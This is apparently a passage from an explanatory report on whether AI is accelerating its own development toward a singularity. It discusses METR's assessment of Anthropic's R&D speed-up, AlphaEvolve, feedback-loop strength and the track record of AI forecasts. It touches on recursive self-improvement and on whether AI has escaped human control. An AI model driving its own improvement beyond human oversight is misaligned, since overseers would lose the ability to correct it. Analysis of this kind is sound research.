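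Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where checking results is relatively fast, such as mathematics. Robots could make checking faster in more of biology. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots would need to do the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and that "we aren't really close".

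### What biology gives back to computing

The most important biological ideas in computing came from neuroscience, most of them decades ago. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logical switches, and artificial neural networks developed from that description. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on what biologists had learned about the visual system of cats. The network whose success in 2012 began the current AI boom descends from his. The central idea of reinforcement learning, which is used to train today's reasoning models, came from studies of how animals learn from rewards. Without these ideas, modern AI might have arrived much later.

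Biology's recent contributions to computing are hard to detect. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training text account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and neither came from new discoveries about the brain. In at least one famous case, computing helped biology: in 1997, neuroscientists used a learning rule from computer science to explain the signals of brain cells that release dopamine.

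Neuroscience may still contribute a great deal to computing, because brains learn from far less data than AI does. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language. If neuroscientists discovered how children learn from so little, and engineers could copy the method, AI might improve more than it did with the transformer. But the comparison may exaggerate the possible gain, since children also learn from sight and touch, and evolution has already shaped their brains.

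The second channel is enhanced researchers. Bostrom imagined a safe, cheap drug that made each of the world's ten million scientists 1% better at thinking. Nobody would notice the change in one person, but the total effect would be like adding about 100,000 scientists. The drugs available today don't seem to do this. Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers three common "smart drugs" before asking them to solve difficult packing problems. The volunteers tried harder on the drugs, but their efforts were less productive.

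Biology has already raised human intelligence by a much cheaper method. American companies began adding iodine to salt in 1924 to prevent thyroid damage from iodine deficiency, which also harms the developing brain. The economists Feyrer, Politi and Weil estimated that iodized salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine. That is more than Shulman and Bostrom projected from selecting the best of ten embryos, and some of those children must have become engineers. But rich countries can't repeat the gain, because it came from correcting a deficiency.

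The third channel is biological hardware. DNA can store data very densely, but writing it is slow and expensive. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski spent about $7,000 to write two megabytes. At that price, a terabyte would cost $3.5 billion. Costs have fallen since then, but DNA still can't compete with hard drives or tape for everyday storage. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a small computer containing living human neurons, and its researchers had earlier trained a dish of about 800,000 cells to play the video game *Pong* a little better than chance. Nobody has shown that such cells do any useful computing better than an ordinary chip.

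Only past ideas from neuroscience, and perhaps improvements in nutrition and health, have had a clear effect on computing. Implants, embryo selection and biological hardware have no measured effect on the pace of AI today. AI has already changed how biologists find protein structures, search databases and plan experiments, so most of the help now goes from AI to biology.

The best argument against this conclusion is that weak help may be enough. In the earlier example of the two-field model, when computing's help to biology had a strength of 0.8, biology's help to computing needed a strength of just over 0.05. An effect that small could easily escape notice. Some of biology's help also arrives decades late, as it did with neural networks, so today's neuroscience might be essential to the AI of the 2040s.

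But that example gave biology a drag of only 0.2, the same as computing's. Research productivity has fallen steeply in medicine, so biology's drag could be higher. If it were 2, biology would need to help computing ten times as strongly. A delay of decades is also a serious weakness if computing can speed itself up in the meantime. Biology could probably change this quickly only by discovering how brains learn so efficiently or by making brain emulation work, and either would look much more like a breakthrough than a small gain.

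## What is observed now that AI does part of AI research

If AI can speed up its own development enough, a runaway in computing would not require advances in biology. Most of the evidence on this used to come from AI companies' accounts of themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far, suggests that AI already speeds up research at one company, mainly by helping people with their ordinary work. However, nobody can yet tell whether the speed-up will keep growing.

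### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, which matters because a new model may help Anthropic's researchers for some time before its release. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the evaluators worked from records and interviews and never tried those models.

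METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

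The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa explains. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

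AI is not the only possible cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause it, but one employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The evaluators guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% is right and the pace has doubled, AI has added 80% to the old pace. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, AI has added about 24%, and if it is 3 times, 160%. So there probably is a feedback loop, but its strength could be anywhere from modest to dramatic.

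The improvements employees described look much more like many small gains than one large one. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Employees told the evaluators that AI mainly assists people. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported early signs that it might soon.

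The timing of the acceleration is less clear. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, a spring 2026 model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models weaken that argument because their scores continue along the steeper line. But if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, a return to normal would also look like an acceleration.

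Progress at twice the earlier pace could continue in two very different ways. If the pace stays there, Anthropic will make as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If the pace instead doubles again after every further two years' worth of the old progress, each step will take half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, and all the later steps will fit into two years. It would take at least a second change of pace to tell which is happening.

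### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

Of the missing evidence, the evidence about bottlenecks is the most relevant to a singularity. The evaluators saw no sign that a shortage of new methods, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. If they are right, one of the main reasons to expect the loop to fade doesn't apply yet. But their view changed several times as they got more detailed information, so they aren't confident in it, and outsiders can't check it.

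Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It also disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

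Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

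### How the companies measure it themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published several measures of their own, and most of them look far more dramatic than a doubling:

| Measure | Result | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models to rate the work |
| Code that a typical engineer adds per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, by counting lines |
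| Employees' speed at their own work with the best internal model | About 12 times, in October 2026 | Anthropic's employees, in informal polls |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small language model | 3 times with Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), 16.5 times with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Anthropic, with an automated test |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements |

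The jump in the first row is compatible with steady improvement, even though it seems to show machines taking over a quarter of the research in six months. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it does most of it under human supervision, so this measure has a threshold. If Claude's part in a hundred similar projects grew gradually from a third to two thirds, the share that it led could go from almost none to nearly all within a few weeks of its part passing half.

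If the 26% of the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the researchers' time and now takes none, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be about 35% faster, not 26%. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and does some work that nobody would have had time for.

Counting code is a flawed way to measure productivity, because people can write a lot of code without getting much done. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

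Employees' estimates are even weaker evidence. They voted with emoji in Slack, a workplace chat program, and their answers concern their own work, not the company's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the twelvefold figure is double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model. People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

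Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. It criticized the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial acceleration before full automation. Six months later, the evaluators reported roughly that.

The twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right. Suppose a project spends half its time on researchers' desk work and half on waiting for models to train. If the desk work becomes twelve times faster and the waiting time stays the same, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. The even split is only an assumption, but it shows how a tool could greatly change a person's experience of their work while the company only doubles its pace.

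The training-code test has the clearest result because a computer can time the program before and after the changes. Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so the original left plenty of room for improvement. That code trained a tiny model on ordinary processors. Engineers have spent years improving the code that trains Anthropic's largest models, so a sixteenfold gain there is very unlikely.

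OpenAI set itself the goal of building an AI research intern. In its September 2026 post on research acceleration, it defined this as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose what to work on. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, which seems consistent with the work of an intern but far from a closed loop in which AI does research without people.

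Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that, according to OpenAI's data, the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. These researchers must have found the agents useful, but seven times the spending could produce much less than seven times the progress.

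### How small savings could compound

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is one of the best-documented examples of AI improving the process that produces AI. It works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it, for example by measuring how fast it runs.
2. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best versions so far into a prompt, and Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the code.
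3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a score.
4. Good versions go into a database, and the system draws on them for the next round.

The method can work even if most of the suggestions are useless, because the scoring program easily filters them out. It works only where a computer can score the result, so DeepMind applied it to problems such as chip use and mathematics.

AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a short program that controls how a chip does a particular calculation, by 23%. The kernel is used in training Gemini, and the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. It also removed some unnecessary parts from a circuit for a future AI chip.

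The first two savings together let the same chips do about 1.7% more training. If engineers found an equally useful pair every month, efficiency would rise by about 23% a year and double in about three years and five months. AI methods as a whole have been improving much faster, about threefold a year by the estimate that Genewein and colleagues used. To match that rate, a company would need about 65 such pairs a year.

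These savings also feed back into the search, because the better-trained Gemini models can power the next version of AlphaEvolve. But the feedback from one round is small. If research went 1.7% faster, a discovery that would have taken 30 days would take 29.5. If each new saving were also 1.7% harder to find than the last, the gain would disappear. If the savings didn't get harder to find, the time between discoveries would keep shrinking, and the whole series would fit into about five years.

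The kernel also shows why savings like these get harder to find. A 23% speed-up reduced total training time by only 1% because the kernel took up about 5% of that time. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would cut the total by no more than about 5%. Engineers then have to move on to another part of the program, and the easy improvements eventually run out.

DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months. However, AlphaEvolve shortened some of the work far more than it improved the result. Optimizing a kernel went from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. According to Ord's analysis of growth, shorter rounds could eventually matter more than the 1% gain, if the slower parts of AI development get shorter too.

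### Why the loop may still be too weak

AlphaEvolve's engineers gave it a precise measure of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to ordinary science. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

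Two cases are a small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the result matches what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI does a great deal of the work and people still supply much of the judgment. It would also explain why Anthropic's research hasn't become many times faster even though Claude writes most of the company's code.

The futurist and author Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that a breakthrough could change the situation.

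Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes several reasons to doubt that one is underway. In OpenAI's data, AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should speed it up less than the last. Further acceleration would also require exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

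METR's assessment, published two months later, challenges the last of these, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his main conclusion. A feedback loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself, like a uranium pile below the critical size. The pile's formula, 1/(1 − *k*), implies that a loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, with a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2, multiplies progress by 1.1 to 1.25. For AI to multiply progress by 1.8, its share of a doubling on METR's guess, *k* would have to be about 0.44.

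That is much stronger than Naam's estimate but still less than half of what a runaway requires. The comparison is rough, since neither he nor METR measured the loop this way, and *k* could keep rising as AI takes on more of the work. But the pace can double even when the loop is too weak to run away.

Cunningham and colleagues similarly found in September 2026 that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, agree that AI progress has accelerated, but point out that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If companies had to keep increasing their spending to maintain the faster pace, the acceleration would end when they could no longer afford to.

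### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, changed his mind in the opposite direction. He used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November 2026 he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects automated AI research to make so much progress in one year that AI would soon equal the best experts in every field.

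Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because that work also benefits from persistence and connecting ideas from different fields.

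Solving problems is only part of research. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of solved problems has limited value to them. An AI company mostly wants to know which method trains a better model, and would welcome a long list of methods that work, even if nobody could explain why.

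Patel's historical example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since others had already identified attention as useful. If so, even the largest advance in recent AI was a combination of known parts, and a machine that kept trying combinations might have found it. Patel's argument undermines a common assumption of the breakthrough account, that large advances need a rare kind of insight.

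A machine that found the transformer might still have missed its value. A computer can check a formal proof completely, and the proof stays correct whatever people use it for, but researchers have to test a new training method by training models, and the result may change with the models' size. The transformer's advantage was modest in small models, so a machine running thousands of small tests could easily have ranked it below a trick that worked well only at that scale.

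AI might avoid the need for large tests by learning to predict large-scale results from small ones, as companies already do with scaling laws. If it can't, each important idea will need a large and expensive test, and progress in AI will be much slower than in mathematics. METR's evaluators expected no shortage of computing power for experiments in the next year, which favors Patel's view, but they had little confidence in this conclusion.

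The two sides disagree about facts that are measurable in principle. Naam relied mostly on public data from before September, while METR had access to unreleased models. They may also be describing different companies, because Anthropic could be accelerating while the industry as a whole is not. Patel expects automating research to multiply the rate of discovery, while Naam expects diminishing returns to absorb most of the gain. Better data on how much progress each additional experiment brings would help decide between them, but that is the kind of information companies have most reason to keep secret.

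### Has the singularity begun?

Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a speech at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so drastically that people find it hard to keep up, and he quoted Vinge's 1993 essay in support.

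Clark's examples come from several fields. AI has proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems and helped researchers design viruses and choose drug candidates. It can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark stresses that all of these rest on the same underlying technology. This doesn't fit neatly into either account of how a singularity would start. The advances are numerous and spread across biology and computing, but much of the progress could stop if that technology stopped improving.

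A list of impressive discoveries doesn't show that science as a whole has sped up. Clark expects most of the general acceleration to come in future years. He observes that research productivity has been falling for half a century, but offers no measurement showing that it has begun to rise.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already rejected such claims from other technology executives. His *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* goes through several definitions and argues that none applies. People can still shut AI systems down, so technology hasn't escaped human control. The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil expects hasn't happened, and people can still see some way into the future. Nobody has built Good's ultraintelligent machine.

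Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Clark uses it for a process that starts when AI begins to speed up discovery, while most of the definitions on Marcus's list describe a condition that process might eventually reach. Someone could accept all of Clark's examples and still agree with Marcus. If a singularity requires that greater-than-human intelligence drive change faster than people can follow, the evidence so far shows only that AI exceeds people at some tasks and that AI development may have sped up at one company.

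People use "recursive self-improvement" just as loosely. Naam notes that it can mean anything from AI making human researchers more productive to AI improving itself without them. It has clearly begun in the weaker sense, and METR's assessment is good evidence for this. It hasn't begun in the stricter sense that The Indian Express uses, in which an AI designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. An executive who announces that self-improvement has started and a critic who denies it may be describing the same work using different definitions.

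A second doubling of the pace of AI progress, if it happens, could be harder to detect than the first. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has a similar problem because its best models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

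## How well such a change can be forecast

It is hard to tell whether AI progress has already sped up at one company, and harder to predict when a runaway might start. The roboticist Alan Winfield said in 2006 that incremental progress implies a long wait for machine intelligence, whereas a breakthrough could come at any time. Tim Tyler makes a similar point in a video about how many insights superintelligent machines would require. He thinks people can estimate how long a big engineering project will take by watching its progress, but that a sudden theoretical discovery might come at almost any moment.

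### Why a sum can be easier to predict than its parts

Suppose progress depends on a hundred attempted advances, each equally likely to add 0 or 2 points. Nobody can predict any one result, but if the attempts are independent, the total averages 100 points with a standard deviation of only 10. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the total falls between 80 and 120 about 96% of the time.

The total becomes much less predictable if the attempts are even weakly linked. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, one attempt's success raises another's chance of success from 50% to 60%. The variance of the total is then 100 from the individual attempts plus 0.2 from each of the 9,900 ordered pairs, or 2,080. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 46, so a total of 50 or 150 would not be unusual.

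More attempts make the total easier to forecast only if the attempts are independent. With 10,000 independent attempts, the standard deviation is 1% of the average total. With a correlation of 0.2 between attempts, it stays at about 45% however many there are.

We can turn these figures into waiting times if we assume that people make ten attempts a year and that a runaway starts at 100 points. In the correlated case, we also assume that all attempts have the same chance of success and that nobody knows beforehand whether that chance is high or low.

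| What starts the runaway | Median wait | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points from independent advances | 10 years | 9 to 11 years |
| 100 points from correlated advances | 10 years | 6 to 26 years |
| One breakthrough with a 10% chance each year | 7 years | 1 to 22 years |

A weak correlation can make the timing of many small advances about as hard to predict as that of one breakthrough. But people learn more while they wait for small advances. After five years they have seen about fifty results, which is enough to estimate the success rate and the remaining wait. If a single breakthrough really has a 10% chance each year, the average wait after ten years without it is still another ten years.

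Convergence makes advances in different fields correlated. Biologists who predict protein shapes, neuroscientists who map the brain and engineers who train AI all use the same kinds of chips and, increasingly, the same AI models. They would all benefit from a better chip and suffer from a collapse in investment. Because these fields help one another, many small advances could lead to runaway progress. This is the best reason to expect such progress, but also a reason to distrust a precise date for it.

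### A trend without a threshold

Even a perfectly steady trend can't be used to predict the date of a change unless someone knows the level at which the change begins. Fermi's team could predict when their reactor would sustain a chain reaction because they knew what neutron counts to look for, but nobody knows the equivalent level for AI.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, as quoted in the blog post *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006). That period ended in 2023, and his wider range, from 2005 to 2030, has about four years left. He was right that computer hardware would keep improving, but he couldn't work out the date from that because he couldn't know how much hardware a superhuman mind needs.

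Later forecasters tried to estimate the threshold from the human brain. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review these attempts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Such models, updated with newer trends, now give dates around 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that AI with the same computing power would be as intelligent as a person.

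Uncertainty about the required computing power matters less when computing power grows quickly. If the requirement is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, and computing power doubles every two years, the date is uncertain by about 27 years. The computation that companies use to train their largest models has grown much faster, roughly four- to sixfold a year. At fivefold growth a year, the same uncertainty amounts to less than six years, as long as companies can keep paying for that growth.

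### How earlier forecasts turned out

Trends in the cost of technology are fairly predictable. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond forecast past costs of 53 technologies using only data from before each forecast date. They assumed that each technology's cost followed a steady trend with random shocks. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, but in a similar way for many different technologies, so they could estimate in advance roughly how wrong a forecast was likely to be.

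Forecasts of particular inventions have been less accurate. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) had experts grade the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributed the better results to steady trends in the technologies that computing relied on. A singularity that also required progress in biology would therefore be harder to date.

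The earliest AI researchers were far too optimistic, partly because they expected a breakthrough. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organization, reports that they thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that studying chess would reveal them as well as anything else would. In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the winning machine relied on fast search and special-purpose chips of little use outside chess.

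Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Forecasters often put it about 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing, and experts seemed to do no better than anyone else. Sarma and colleagues repeat this comparison, but according to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the predictions seem to have been sorted by whether they relied on unexplained expert opinion, not by whether an expert had made them. Brooks, Kurzweil and Good were among those who appeared in both groups, so the similarity between the groups is less surprising.

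People who have studied futurists more broadly disagree about how well futurists predict. Holden Karnofsky, in his blog Cold Takes, considered predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, among others. Asimov and Clarke were right about equally often, but Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less impressive. He thought the writers weren't "blindly casting about", though he admitted that there is no clear standard for a good record. Linch (2022) summarizes a later review by the programmer Dan Luu, who found the record of futurists "overall quite bad". Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because a reviewer has to judge how hard each prediction was to make, which is difficult once the outcome is known.

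### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* quotes the usual breakdown of 147 predictions since the 1990s, in which 115 were correct and 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

Independent graders have been much less generous. *Assessing Kurzweil* divided his predictions for 2009, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated about as many true as false, which Armstrong, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, thought was pretty good for ten-year forecasts.

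Armstrong then had 34 volunteers grade the same book's predictions for 2019, split into 105 statements. Slashdot gives the results:

| Rating | Share of the 2019 ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

About half of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were at least roughly right, compared with a quarter of his twenty-year ones. He expected, for example, that people would control computers mostly by speech and gesture by 2019.

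The scores depend partly on the graders. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also had trouble scoring his predictions. A charitable reader can judge a vague prediction basically true when a strict reader would judge it false. Many of the predictions depend on the same progress in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each pair of the 105 statements had a correlation of 0.2, the full set would provide about as much evidence as five independent predictions.

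Kurzweil may also have been right about many things but expected them too early. Some readers have suggested that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. That would be a respectable record for predicting what will happen, but a poor one for dating a singularity. He has predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. His general success rate is weak evidence for either prediction, because both events are much harder to forecast than the spread of portable computers.

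### Grading Brooks

Brooks published his dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that they held up pretty well but that he was a little too optimistic overall. By July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he had declared seven more either correct or too optimistic, without waiting for their dates to arrive, which left 19 open.

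He deserves credit for stating his dates in advance. But in most of his entries he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year, which is correct if the technology is late or never arrives. For example, he predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right by a wide margin, but he didn't need to know when they would reach 30%.

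Brooks also grades his own predictions. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would take people between places of their choice before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo already sells a service very close to this. Brooks doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff still advise the cars when they get stuck. That is a reasonable distinction, but another grader might have marked the prediction wrong.

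Brooks's most interesting success was his 2018 forecast that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He also thought someone had already written the key paper. The transformer paper had come out in June 2017, and large language models became the next big thing in 2023. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. He was right to expect a big advance, but it didn't replace deep learning, because language models are a form of deep learning.

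Despite his experience as an engineer, he also failed to foresee how much gradual growth would increase the number of Falcon 9 launches. SpaceX had launched the rocket 46 times by 2018 and 582 times eight years later. The total grew by about 38% a year, though no single launch was a breakthrough.

Brooks thinks people often make mistakes by assuming that different kinds of progress happen at the same speed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he says that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid demonstrations, and that even software usually takes another twenty or more to spread widely. He says that reshaping the world economy takes over fifty years, while excitement can build within months. When a reader suggested that AI might be speeding this up, Brooks replied that people make the same mistake about every technology.

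His examples are a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change within two years of a laboratory result. They are weaker evidence about the start of a runaway, because an AI company can use a new model for research the day it finishes training, without waiting for other firms to adopt it. If machines do most of the research, the ten to twenty years that new ideas take could also get shorter, and none of the past examples can test that.

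### What researchers say about the route

Most surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive, but *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, by the market research company Emerj, also asked how. Emerj surveyed 32 researchers with PhDs, almost all of them in AI. They described the route they expected in their own words, and Emerj sorted the answers into categories.

| Route | People | When they expected it |
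|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence creep", a slow and piecemeal increase | 8 | None by 2035, one between 2036 and 2060, most of the rest after 2100 |
| Merger of humans and machines | 5 with dates | Two by 2035, one between 2036 and 2060, two between 2061 and 2100 |
| AI modeled on the brain | 3 | One by 2035, two around the middle of the century |
| Intelligence explosion | 2 | By 2035 |
| Brain emulation | 1 | In the 23rd century or later |

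Emerj reports that 19% of respondents expected a merger, more than chose any other scenario. Its percentages fit a total of about 26 answers better than 32, so the 19% was probably five people. Even if the 32 researchers had been a random sample, a count of eight would be consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 43% of all such researchers.

The categories also overlap. Andras Kornai, in the "creep" group, thought the singularity had already started and hardly anyone had noticed. Another member expected AI's capacity and generality to rise steadily past human levels, without any sudden awakening. Someone who expected brain implants to improve gradually could have fitted both this group and the merger group.

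The survey is also old. Its page has no date, but it mentions a Go program from late 2017 and its earliest date range starts in 2021, so the researchers were probably writing a few years before ChatGPT. Their answers fit Winfield's remark, since the gradualists expected the longest wait. But the gradualists disagreed widely about the date and about how much steady progress was necessary, and one chose a range that ran to the year 3000.

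Since then, the link between the expected route and the expected date has largely reversed. Sarma and colleagues describe "scaling maximalists", who expect today's methods to reach artificial general intelligence by the late 2020s or early 2030s with more computing power and modest improvements. People who think that AI needs new ideas generally expect it later, from the mid-2030s to the 2040s if limited changes are enough, and in the 2050s or later if radical ones are needed. The gradual route now looks shorter because gradual progress has been fast and nobody can say when someone will find a missing idea.

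In a larger survey in 2022, AI Impacts asked AI researchers directly about the intelligence explosion. The median respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Assuming that machines did reach human level, the median estimate was a 10% chance that they would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty.

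### Current forecasts

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things:

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI, under stricter rules | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
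| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines could do every job | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats a top professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions, and about 1,800 or 1,900 people had answered each of these questions. The site has to set tests that someone can check, which may lead to earlier dates. The stricter question includes some robotics, such as assembling a model car.

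The 2023 dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* come from an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. If machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every job, yet the median date for jobs was 69 years later than the one for tasks. The researchers may have been thinking about laws and customs when asked about jobs, or they may have had no settled opinion and responded to the wording.

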